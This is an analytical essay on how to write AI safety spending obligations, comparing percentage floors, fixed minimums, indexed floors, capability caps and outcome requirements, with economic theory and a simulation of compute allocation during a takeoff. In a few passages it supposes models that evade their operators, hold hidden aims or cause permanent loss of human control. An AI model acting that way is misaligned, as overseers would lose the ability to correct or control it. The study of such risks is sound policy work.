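# Percentage floors, absolute minimums and outcome requirements for AI safety effort

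## The safety obligation and four ways to write it

An AI safety obligation requires companies that build artificial intelligence to work on making their systems less likely to cause serious harm. A government can impose one by law, or companies can accept one by pledge or contract. The obligation can require a share of the company's research resources, a fixed amount, an amount that rises as the company or its models grow, or a demonstrated level of safety with no amount specified. These four designs reward different behavior, leave different loopholes and require an inspector to measure different things. Few such obligations have ever bound an AI company, so the case for one design over another rests partly on economic theory, simulations and the experience of other industries.

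### Compute, agents and two kinds of research

Compute is the processing work that computer chips do. Training an AI model takes a great deal of it, because thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The finished model uses additional compute each time it answers a question, a step called inference. The common unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip used for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public compute accounts, converts the hours on different chips to a single measure such as the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip.

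A frontier company, one that builds the most capable models, uses its chips mainly for what the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes as serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, list some of its open problems: how to supervise a model that can produce false but convincing work, how to understand what happens inside it, and how to find out before release whether it has dangerous abilities. A chip running a safety experiment can't earn revenue from customers or be used for capability research at the same time.

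Plenty of research is both safety and capability work. For example, a better method for catching a model's mistakes may also make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability as capability work, regardless of its effect on safety.

A few years ago a rule about compute would have missed most safety effort, because most of it was people thinking, reading and writing code. AI agents have changed this, because they run on chips and so their labor uses compute. An agent is a model that carries out a many-step task with limited supervision. It can write the code for an experiment, launch it, read the results and try again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a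 day at list prices. The company also points out that an automated AI researcher can be an automated safety researcher.

There is some evidence that such labor is worth buying. An August 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, divides the automation of AI research into engineering, where agents write and run the code, and research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. The report cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which models from the developer Anthropic improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, but if the result holds more widely, a company told to do more safety research can reassign chips to it instead of waiting until it can hire.

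Chip time still measures input. According to OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. A company could therefore assign a large amount of agent labor to safety but too few of the people who decide what is worth doing.

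### Four formulas

Let S stand for a company's safety effort over some period, in GPU-hours or any other unit.

A percentage floor has the form S ≥ pB, where p is a fixed fraction and B is the base, the total to which the fraction applies. The base matters as much as the fraction. Dean and Larsen illustrate their accounts with a company that puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into research without significant capability effects, with most of the rest going to customers. That 4% of all compute is about 6% of research compute. The same conduct would therefore breach a 5% floor if the base were all compute but meet it if the base were research compute.

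An absolute minimum has the form S ≥ A, where A is the same quantity for every company that the rule covers.

An indexed floor has the form S ≥ f(X), where X might be the company's revenue, its spending on capability research, its compute or the measured ability of its models, and f sets how the obligation rises with X. A percentage floor is strictly the simplest case, f(X) = pX, but in most indexed floors the percentage itself changes. For example, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, proposes a floor tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Companies would have to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time the score reaches 205, and more as it rises further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

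An outcome requirement has the form R ≥ r, where R is a measured safety result, with higher values meaning safer, and r is the level the company must reach. It sets no condition on S. One way to show the result is a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument, with falsifiable claims and evidence, that a system will not cross certain red lines. Another way is to reach a milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a stated point.

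### From a share to a ratio

People often hear "a third for safety" as "a third as much as for capability". These are different rules. Suppose the base is safety research plus capability research, and write C for the latter. Then the floor S ≥ p(S + C) rearranges to (1 − p)S ≥ pC, and so to

S ≥ kC, where k = p/(1 − p).

If p is one-third, k is one-half, which means one unit of safety for every two of capability. A company that put a third as much into safety as into capability would give safety only a quarter of the total. For a company with 1,000,000 units of research compute, these two readings of "one-third" differ by about 83,000 units.

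The ratio k also determines how much safety research a company at the floor must add when it expands capability research. Under a 10% floor, k is one-ninth, so the company must add one unit of safety research for every nine units of capability research. Under a 20% floor, it must add one for every four. Doubling the floor more than doubles the ratio, and under a 50% floor the company must do as much safety research as capability research.

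### Three invented developers

This example compares three rules by applying each to three imaginary developers with 1,000,000, 200,000 and 20,000 units of research compute. The rules are a 10% floor, an absolute minimum of 20,000 units, and an indexed schedule that works like income tax, with 5% required on the first 100,000 units and 15% on everything above.

| Research compute | 10% floor | Minimum of 20,000 | 5% on the first 100,000, then 15% |
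|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 20,000 (2%) | 140,000 (14%) |
| 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 20,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |

With these numbers, all three rules require the same amount from the middle developer, so they differ only in how they treat size. The absolute minimum takes a very small share of the largest developer's compute but all of the smallest's, leaving the smallest with none for capability research. The schedule requires 140 times as much from the largest developer as from the smallest, though the largest has only 50 times the compute.

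The rules diverge again when compute grows. Gan points out that a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount; in Gan's scenario, a 5% share is twice as much compute after six months as at the start. If the middle developer's compute doubles to 400,000 units, the 10% floor rises to 40,000. The absolute minimum stays at 20,000, which is now 5% of the total. The schedule requires 50,000, or 12.5%. So a legislature that sets an absolute minimum in a year of fast growth has to keep raising it to prevent it from shrinking as a share of the total.

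An outcome requirement adds no column to this table because it does not set an amount of effort. The largest developer might meet it with 5,000 units after a lucky discovery, or miss it with 300,000. The smallest might have to do almost nothing, since, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. This is attractive because the burden rises with the danger. The difficulty lies in R. Bengio and colleagues also warn that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and a rule that depends on such tests can be no more reliable than they are.

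### Where the one-third figure comes from

The best-known number in this debate is one-third, which dates from October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain. In *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, Mukherjee reported for Reuters on 24 October that leading researchers wanted companies and governments to give at least that share of their AI research and development (R&D) funding to safety and ethical use. The reported paper was by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Bengio and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The final version, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, says that big technology companies and public funders should spend no less than a third of what they budget for AI R&D on the open safety problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Gillian Hadfield,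 a co-author, said in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the publication, that one-third "should be the minimum".

A second call came within days of the first. Scientists from China, North America and Europe had met near Oxford earlier that October for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Their joint statement appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dated 31 October. In it, they call on leading developers to make a "minimum spending commitment" on AI safety equal to one-third of their AI research and development, and on government agencies to support academic and non-profit work at that rate or higher. Bengio, Hadfield, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both texts, so the two calls are hardly independent.

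Neither text shows how the one-third figure was derived. The *Science* paper does describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if the budget held only safety and capability work, a third for safety would leave twice as much for capability. The phrase fits only if roughly another third of the budget goes to something that is neither, or if "comparable" is meant loosely. The texts also differ on what counts toward the third. The paper includes "ethical use", the English text of the joint statement has "AI safety", and the Chinese text has AI safety research. None of this mattered much in an appeal meant to shift priorities at a time when, by the paper's estimate, 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, but in a statute each difference would move large sums.

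Both documents also contain an outcome requirement. The joint statement calls for developers of the most advanced models to demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross defined red lines, and the paper proposes that governments put the burden of proof on developers through safety cases. In 2023, then, scientists asked companies and funders to commit to the share but wanted the state to enforce the outcome. Other figures also circulated that year, including OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

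Systematic comparisons of these rules appeared in 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Detailed proposals followed within weeks. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, compared percentage and absolute limits with a ceiling on assessed risk, and suggested adjusting the percentages as measured capability changes. By then, compute had replaced budgets as the usual unit for measuring safety effort.

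### A floor on safety and a cap on capability

Many of the 2026 proposals limit capability research directly. A cap has the form C ≤ cK, where C is the compute used for capability research, K is all of a company's compute, and c is the largest fraction that capability research may take. A cap is easy to confuse with a floor on safety because both are meant to shift the balance toward safety, but a company can obey either one while defeating the purpose of the other.

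Suppose the largest of the three invented developers spends 100,000 units on safety and 900,000 on capability, and a new rule requires safety to make up a third of research. The company can move 350,000 units from serving customers to safety. Safety then has 450,000 units, exactly a third of the new research total of 1,350,000, and capability research still has its 900,000. In Gan's model, too, when the extra safety compute comes from serving customers, each new level of capability arrives as early as it would have without the extra safety work.

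A cap has the opposite gap, since compute taken from capability research need not go to safety. In the blog version of the compute reallocation proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an illustrative company whose capability work, including a little customer traffic that feeds back into training, falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 points freed, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that screen for misuse, and 7 to research without significant capability effects. Safety's share of research compute rises from about 6% to 37%, enough to satisfy the one-third call, but the compute going to safety research doesn't quite triple, and the share rises mostly because capability work shrinks.

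OpenAI's records give a small example of where displaced compute goes. In August 2026, the company restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons. In the training workloads it analyzed, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction was not a cap on capability research as a whole, which would prevent that shift to other models. Still, the chips went to the next most useful work the researchers had at hand, which was more training and experiments.

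Floors and caps also place different demands on definitions. Under a floor, a company gains by stretching the definition of "safety", while under a cap it gains by getting work classified as anything other than capability, whether that is safety or something else. Writing with caps in mind, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the cap. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. That definition is useless for a floor, which can't require safety effort without defining it.

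## Economic theory: the incentives each design creates

A profit-seeking company responds to a rule mainly according to how the rule changes the cost of its next decision. Suppose a developer can buy any amount of compute at a price w per unit and earns nothing from safety research. With no rule, it buys compute for capability research until the last unit earns just w. Each of the four designs can raise this developer's total costs, but they differ in how much they add to the cost of one more unit of capability research.

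### The cost of one more unit

A percentage floor on research compute works out to S ≥ kC, so every unit of capability research obliges the company to buy k units of safety research as well. The full cost of the unit is

w + wk = w(1 + k).

At a floor of one-third, k is one-half, so capability research becomes 50% more expensive. A 10% floor makes it about 11% more expensive, and a 50% floor doubles its price. The developer drops the projects that were worth running only at the old price. The floor therefore works like a tax on capability research that the developer pays by doing safety research.

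An absolute minimum costs wA however much capability research the company does. Each additional unit of capability research still costs w, so a developer that stays in business does exactly as much of it as before. The minimum can affect whether a company operates, since one whose profits without the minimum would be less than wA does better to leave the market or never enter. It also gives companies a reason to merge, because two companies that become one owe A once instead of twice.

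Under an indexed floor, the incentive to expand depends on how steeply the obligation rises with research compute. The middle developer in the earlier example, with 200,000 units of research compute, owed 20,000 units of safety effort under all three rules. But its next unit of capability research costs w under the absolute minimum, 11% more under the 10% floor, and about 18% more under the schedule, which applies a 15% rate at that size. A legislature can therefore discourage expansion by making the schedule steeper, without raising the total obligation.

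The choice of index determines which activity becomes more expensive. A floor tied to revenue adds a cost to each sale but doesn't change the price of an experiment. A floor tied to the measured ability of a company's own models gives the company a reason to keep its score low and, if the requirement jumps at some score, to stop just below it. A floor tied to the best model in the industry largely avoids this problem because most companies can't affect the index, though the leader still can.

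An outcome requirement works similarly, but no legislator sets the ratio of safety research to capability research. Suppose one more unit of capability research lowers the safety result R by as much as j units of safety research would raise it. A company that is just meeting the requirement then pays w(1 + j) for that unit and the safety research that offsets it. For a harmless experiment j is zero, while for a training run that gives a model a dangerous new ability it might be five. A percentage floor applies the same ratio, k, to both. The company can also restore R in other ways, such as monitoring more closely, restricting access or not building the dangerous model, and it will choose whichever is cheapest. This is the main economic argument for outcome requirements, and it holds only if an inspector can observe R.

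### When the company cannot buy more chips

Over a few months, a developer may have to work with the chips it already has. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Using a chip for one purpose then costs the developer whatever the chip would have earned elsewhere, often by serving customers.

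The effect of a percentage floor now depends on its base. If the base covers only research, each unit of capability research takes 1 + k units away from customers. If it covers all compute, the company owes pK, which is fixed as long as K is fixed. A percentage floor on all compute therefore works like an absolute minimum in the short run and doesn't favor customers over capability research.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 units and, without a rule, would split them equally between capability research and serving customers. Suppose also that making either activity 1% more expensive reduces it by about 1%.

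| Rule | Safety | Capability | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% of all compute | 100,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Minimum of 100,000 | 100,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 20% of research compute | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |

All three rules produce the same safety effort, but the company takes all of it from capability research under the research base and half of it from customers under the other two. Once the company can buy chips again, the all-compute floor and the absolute minimum have different effects. Under the 10% floor, the company has to buy ten chips to get nine it can use freely, which also makes serving customers 11% more expensive. The floor therefore taxes an activity that contributes little to the next model beyond revenue and data. It also gives the company a reason to license its models to a cloud provider, whose chips might fall outside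 the base.

Chips are less interchangeable in practice than this example assumes. According to the filing that Gan quotes, leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company's needs poorly if those needs change. If chips built for serving customers can't run large experiments, extra safety compute has to come out of capability research, whatever base the percentage is calculated on. Losing compute also need not slow research proportionally. In Gan's main scenario, research pace rises with the square root of compute, so a developer that gave up a third of its capability compute would slow by about 18%.

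Each form burdens different companies, so the choice between them is partly a dispute over who pays. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control Standards* compares five ways of writing a pollution limit and suggests that the form a government picks may reveal which interest groups have power. By the same logic, the largest AI developer would probably lobby for an absolute minimum, and a company that mostly serves customers would probably want a percentage floor based only on research.

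### The subsidy to whatever counts as safety

So far safety research has earned the company nothing. In fact some of it pays, for example by making a model more reliable. Let V′(C) be what one more unit of capability research earns and U′(S) what one more unit of safety research earns. When the floor forces the company to do more safety research than it would choose, its most profitable plan satisfies

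V′(C) = w + λk and U′(S) = w − λ.

λ is what the company would gain if it were allowed to do one unit less of safety research. The company behaves as though it paid a tax of λk on each unit of capability research and received a subsidy of λ on each unit of safety research. Because S equals kC at the floor, the total tax equals the total subsidy. If safety work returns 60 cents on the dollar, λ is 40 cents, and a one-third floor makes capability research 20% more expensive instead of 50%.

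The subsidy goes to anything the rule counts as safety research. Two qualifying projects might cost the same, but one reduces risk by ten points and earns nothing, while the other reduces it by one point and returns 60 cents on the dollar. A company with a quota to fill picks the second. Raising the floor will eventually force it to fund the first too, but only after it runs out of qualifying projects that bring in revenue.

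Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) found the same structure in low carbon fuel standards, which limit the average carbon emitted per unit of energy. Such a standard implicitly taxes gasoline, which is dirtier than the standard, and subsidizes ethanol, which is cleaner but still emits carbon. Producers can comply by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, and the most profitable response is to do both. If ethanol sales grow enough, total emissions rise. They prove that the standard generally can't reach the efficient outcome, and that in some conditions the best standard is one too weak to have any effect. They extend the argument to any rule that limits a rate when its purpose is to change a level. For example, a school judged on its exam pass rate can improve the rate by having fewer weak students sit the exam.

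A percentage floor can speed up capability progress if safety research also improves capability. Suppose each unit of safety research advances capability a tenth as much as a unit of capability research does. A developer with 900,000 units of capability research and 100,000 of safety research becomes subject to a rule that at least one-third of its research must be on safety. Because it is in a close race, it cuts capability research only to 880,000 units and expands safety research to 440,000. The cut removes 20,000 units of capability progress, but the extra safety research adds 34,000, so capability advances slightly faster than before. The developer may still be safer, since it now does more than four times as much safety research, but the floor would not have slowed capability progress as some supporters might have intended.

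The fuel evidence suggests that this may not be the usual case. Based on simulations of the American market, Holland and colleagues judged an increase in emissions unlikely. The bigger problem was cost. Cutting carbon intensity by 10% cost between $307 and $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, while an alternative design achieved the same reduction for $60 to $868 per ton.

The alternative divides emissions by the energy produced in some past period, so selling more ethanol no longer earns credit. An AI rule could likewise use last year's research compute as its base. Its effect would depend on which activity it covers. A rule that capability research may use at most two-thirds of last year's total caps capability research without rewarding extra safety work. A rule that safety research must equal at least one-third of last year's total sets an absolute minimum specific to the company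 and does not tax this year's capability research. An ordinary percentage floor combines the two. If the base is updated every year, some of the tax returns with a delay, because expansion this year raises next year's obligation.

### Setting an amount without knowing the costs

A regulator has to choose p, A or r before it knows what compliance will cost. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which kind of instruction copes better with such ignorance. The regulator can order a quantity, or it can name a price and let producers decide how much to supply. In the safety case, an absolute minimum is a quantity order, and the matching price would be a payment for each unit of safety effort. With full knowledge the two give identical results. With uncertain costs, the expected advantage of the price is approximately

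σ²(γ − β) / 2γ²,

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of an additional unit, γ is how fast that cost rises with output, and β is how fast the benefit of an additional unit falls. A quantity order is better when β is larger than γ. If costs are nearly flat, a small mistake in the price produces a large mistake in the amount, and if benefits fall steeply around the target, that mistake does a lot of damage.

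Weitzman's clearest case for ordering a quantity instead of setting a price is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it makes sense to order that number even though setting a price would spread the work more efficiently. AI safety may be similar, if companies lose control of their systems when they do less than some amount of research and keep control when they do more. In that case, the regulator should order that amount.

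The analogy is weaker when nobody knows how much is needed. Suppose the required share of compute is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Then each additional percentage point within that range raises the chance of having done enough by the same 2.2 points. The expected benefit rises in a straight line, so β is zero and the formula favors the price. The emergency argument for a fixed amount therefore requires at least a rough idea of the amount. The one-third figure doesn't provide that, because its proponents published no derivation for it.

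A race between companies, by contrast, favors requiring a set quantity of safety research over paying for it. Weitzman shows that quantity orders become more attractive relative to prices when costs and benefits rise together, because a producer facing a fixed price cuts output when it is most valuable. A developer loses the most by giving up compute when a rival is close behind, which is plausibly also when hurried work is most dangerous. A payment for safety research would then produce the least research when it is most needed.

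Having more producers favors a price, because a price shifts work toward those who can do it cheaply. With four producers whose costs vary independently, quantity orders would do better than a price only if benefits curved more than four times as sharply as costs. But frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably move together, which would bring the threshold closer to that for a single producer.

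Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves, fairly small errors and benefits that a planner can express in money. It also assumes that society can live with a bad instruction until the next revision. Rare, irreversible harm fits these assumptions badly. Too little safety effort could leave no chance to revise the instruction, and averaging over many possible outcomes can obscure the rare harm. This favors setting the instruction too high rather than too low, whether it is a price or a quantity.

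An indexed floor offers a way to adjust the amount without a new decision each time. Suppose the loss from a wrong requirement grows with the square of the error. Write S* for the ideal amount of safety effort, which varies with circumstances, and v for the adjustment that the index makes to the requirement. If the fixed and indexed requirements start from the same average, indexing reduces the expected loss when

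Cov(S*, v) > ½ Var(v).

An indexed floor fits better than a fixed minimum only if the ideal amount of safety effort moves, on average, by more than half as much as the indexed requirement. If a company's compute doubles, its 10% floor might rise from 100,000 units to 200,000. If the ideal amount has risen from 100,000 to 160,000, the indexed floor is 40,000 too high, while a fixed minimum of 100,000 would be 60,000 too low. If the ideal amount has risen only to 140,000, the fixed minimum is closer. This test uses squared error, which treats too much and too little as equally bad. Where a shortfall risks catastrophe and an excess only wastes chips, a generous index can be worth having even if it fails the test.

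### Rewarding only what an inspector can measure

Every rule described so far needs a number that leaves something out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's care or attention to detail. For a flat fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing early moves all of those hours into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best bonus is zero, even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

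An outcome requirement works like a bonus paid only for measurable results. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests in a standard test, and an inspector can count the refusals. It is much harder to measure whether the model has aims that its makers failed to notice, which may matter more. A company that must pass the test and gets no credit for anything else will move its researchers to work on the test. Effort floors have a similar problem, because GPU-hours are easier to count than good ideas.

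Rewarding measured work does more damage when that work competes with unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task is more justified when doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. A demanding safety test is useful if researchers learn how the model works by preparing for it, but if they mainly learn how to pass, the reward should be weak.

The case for a flat fee also assumes that the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Many safety researchers probably would, so a guaranteed budget with few conditions could work well for them. But managers who care only about profit could assign the budget to whatever helps the next product. The same floor may therefore produce good safety research at one company and little of it at another.

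Another way to encourage work that nobody can measure is to make competing work less attractive. In the model, employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when they can't judge performance on the job. For AI, this is an argument for capping capability research, and it gets stronger the worse the safety tests are. But the cap also has to cover serving customers if the freed compute would go there.

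Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could make one team responsible for passing required evaluations and give another a protected budget for open-ended research. A rule that let the developer count both teams toward one floor would weaken this separation, because the developer could meet the whole floor with evaluation work.

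### Harm that is rare and too large to pay for

Pollution regulators have long had to choose between rules about methods and rules about results. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that emissions are the preferred basis for a standard at a fixed source such as a factory, because they are easy to measure and closely tied to the damage. The choice is less clear for runoff from fields, which may be impossible to observe. In AI safety, the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks is something like factory emissions, while the chance that a model will one day evade its operators is more like runoff.

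An outcome requirement for catastrophic risk has to rely on some sign of danger that appears before any harm, because a record without disasters is weak evidence that a company has complied. Suppose the rule allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year. A company running ten times that risk would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 99% for a company at that limit.

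When results are this hard to see, rules about visible methods can work better. *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* (Montero, 2005) analyzes a regulator that can see each firm's pollution-control technology but neither its emissions nor its output. In some cases, a uniform standard then leads to lower emissions and higher social welfare than a market in pollution permits. The equivalent for AI might be a requirement to run a particular monitoring system, even when no one can measure how much risk it removes.

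Hueth and Melkonyan (2003) set out when each kind of standard is efficient. Prescribing a technology is efficient when the regulator knows nearly as much about the options as the firm does and measuring performance is expensive. Monitoring what the firm does is efficient when monitoring is cheap. Requiring a result is efficient when the penalty needed to enforce it is unlikely to bankrupt the firm.

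Measuring safety performance is expensive, but prescribing a technique instead could lock in a bad one, because regulators know less than developers about the available techniques and developers don't yet know which will work on stronger models. An effort floor avoids this risk by letting developers choose their methods, and measuring compute may prove cheaper than judging safety. This argument for a floor has some force, but it rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

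Catastrophic risk causes the most trouble for the bankruptcy condition. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm and the company responsible has $100 billion in assets. A $50 million precaution that cut the probability of the accident by one in 10,000 would be worth buying, because it would reduce society's expected harm by $100 million. But the company can lose only what it owns, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $10 million, and a company that cares only about profit wouldn't buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Raising the fine above what the company can pay doesn't help, and a company can make the problem worse by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. If the accident also destroyed the courts or the economy, even the threat of losing the $100 billion wouldn't deter the company.

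An outcome requirement therefore has to apply before the harm. A regulator that can refuse permission to release a model can threaten the company's profits from that model without relying on a court to collect damages afterward. If training the model is itself dangerous, permission has to come before training. Either way, a company can defeat the safety test by taking it repeatedly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company may take the test ten times, with independent results, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once. The regulator would have to limit or count the attempts, or require a higher standard after each failure.

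### How much capability research a floor displaces

These results mostly show the direction of each effect, but a legislature choosing a percentage also needs to know its size. The most important unknown is how much a developer cuts capability research when it becomes more expensive. Economists express this as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which an activity falls when its price rises by 1%. For example, a developer might start with 1,000,000 units of capability research and no safety research, be able to buy compute freely, and then come under a one-third floor.

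| Elasticity | Capability research | Safety research | Total research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 816,000 | 408,000 | 1,225,000 |
| 1 | 667,000 | 333,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 444,000 | 222,000 | 667,000 |

The same rule cuts capability research by 18% or 56%, depending on the developer, and the developer that cuts it most does the least safety research. At an elasticity of 2, safety research peaks at 250,000 units under a 50% floor. A stricter floor would reduce safety research because capability research would shrink faster than the ratio of safety to capability research rose.

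Theory doesn't determine the elasticity, which probably depends on who else the rule covers. A developer that is the only one covered may continue its capability research at almost any price for fear of falling behind. If the rule also covers its competitors, they can all slow down without changing their relative positions. Theory also doesn't determine how much of the work that counts as safety also advances capability, how quickly safety research reduces risk, or how often an inspector's test is wrong. Assigning plausible values to these quantities and letting several developers respond to one another requires a purpose-built model.

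## Simulations of AI developers under safety shares and risk limits

In 2026, Gan built a model of this kind to study how much compute a regulator should move into safety research, when to move it, and whether to take it from customers or capability research. Its risk figures follow from assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model is most useful for testing which conclusions hold when those inputs change.

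### How the model works

The model simulates one company through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without a rule, the period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

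Write C for the compute used for capability research, as before. Capability then advances at the rate

pace = φ × C^½,

where φ is the research ability of the company's best model and grows tenfold over the period. The exponent, ½, is the elasticity of research speed to compute. Halving capability research's share delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, partly because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

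Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, N, which reduces the danger of every later model:

monthly hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−N).

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both rise with capability. Slowing down leaves the total danger from steps unchanged but adds months of exposure to existing models, so it helps only if the company learns something in the extra time. At a 5% safety share, a month of work removes 8.3% of all later danger. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

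The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period.

Nobody has measured the most important inputs. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an illustration. Gan assumed the compute shares, the square roots and the tenfold growth. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another number in the same example, a guess that strict limits on risk could lower the 75% to about 40%, and treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff. That choice makes safety research quite productive and builds in the assumption that early time is valuable.

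### Why early safety work is worth more

Gan's regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff (about two months' worth), and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

If customers give up the compute at a constant rate, this budget raises safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The best schedule Gan found uses the same budget but lowers the probability to 51%. It gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first, then reduces the share in stages to 5%. A simpler schedule, with a share of 26% at first and 5% later, lowers the probability to 52%.

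| Probability with no rule | Constant 14.8% share | Front-loaded share |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The fall from 75% to 51% and the fall from 25% to 14% both occur because front-loaded safety research removes about 48% of the total hazard H. Someone who thinks 75% is far too high can therefore still accept this proportional reduction in hazard, if they also accept the assumed productivity of safety research.

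Doing safety work early gives better results for two reasons. Knowledge gained in the first month protects every later model, but by the last month there is almost nothing left to protect. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Capability rises slowly at first, so the simpler schedule stays above 5% until about month 12 of 18. By the end, total compute has grown eightfold, so 5% of it is about one and a half times as much as 26% was at the start.

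The result could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive. Gan shows that productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff for safety's share to grow relative to customers' share. The case for early work also weakens if danger continues after the takeoff, or if learning depends on the amount of safety compute rather than its share.

Several proposals would do the opposite and raise the safety share as capability rises, including the forum proposal for 25% by 205 ECI points. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent it all on capability research, and moving to 25% once the rule seems to produce safety progress. That is a sensible way to test a rule, but Gan's model includes no such test because it assumes that all compute assigned to safety produces safety knowledge from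 the first day. If a rule needs a trial period, Gan's result is a reason to hold the trial before the takeoff begins.

### Customers or capability research

A unit of compute adds the same amount to safety research whether it comes from customers or from capability research, but only taking it from capability research delays new models. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each model, so in Gan's baseline a unit taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when the takeoff ends.

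The better source of compute for the extra safety research therefore depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. If they all can, customers will eventually receive 95% of compute, so delay loses a lot and the extra compute should come from the customers' share. If the chips are unsuitable and customers stay at 45%, some should come from capability research too. The break-even point is 63.5%.

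This threshold depends heavily on the company's starting allocation, but barely on the assumed probability of catastrophe or the length of the takeoff. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source regardless of how many chips customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. The answer also changes if research speed responds only weakly to compute, or if customers value additional compute much less than Gan assumes.

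When the floor is modest, however, the timing of safety compute matters more than where it comes from. In the baseline, letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the best schedule by at most 0.9 percentage points, while front-loading improves on a constant share by 6.7 points. With a budget six times as large, cutting capability research adds another 9 to 16 points, because there is little customer compute left to take. The choice between a research base and an all-compute base affects who gives up the chips, so it matters most when the floor is high.

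### Choosing a share before knowing how safety research works

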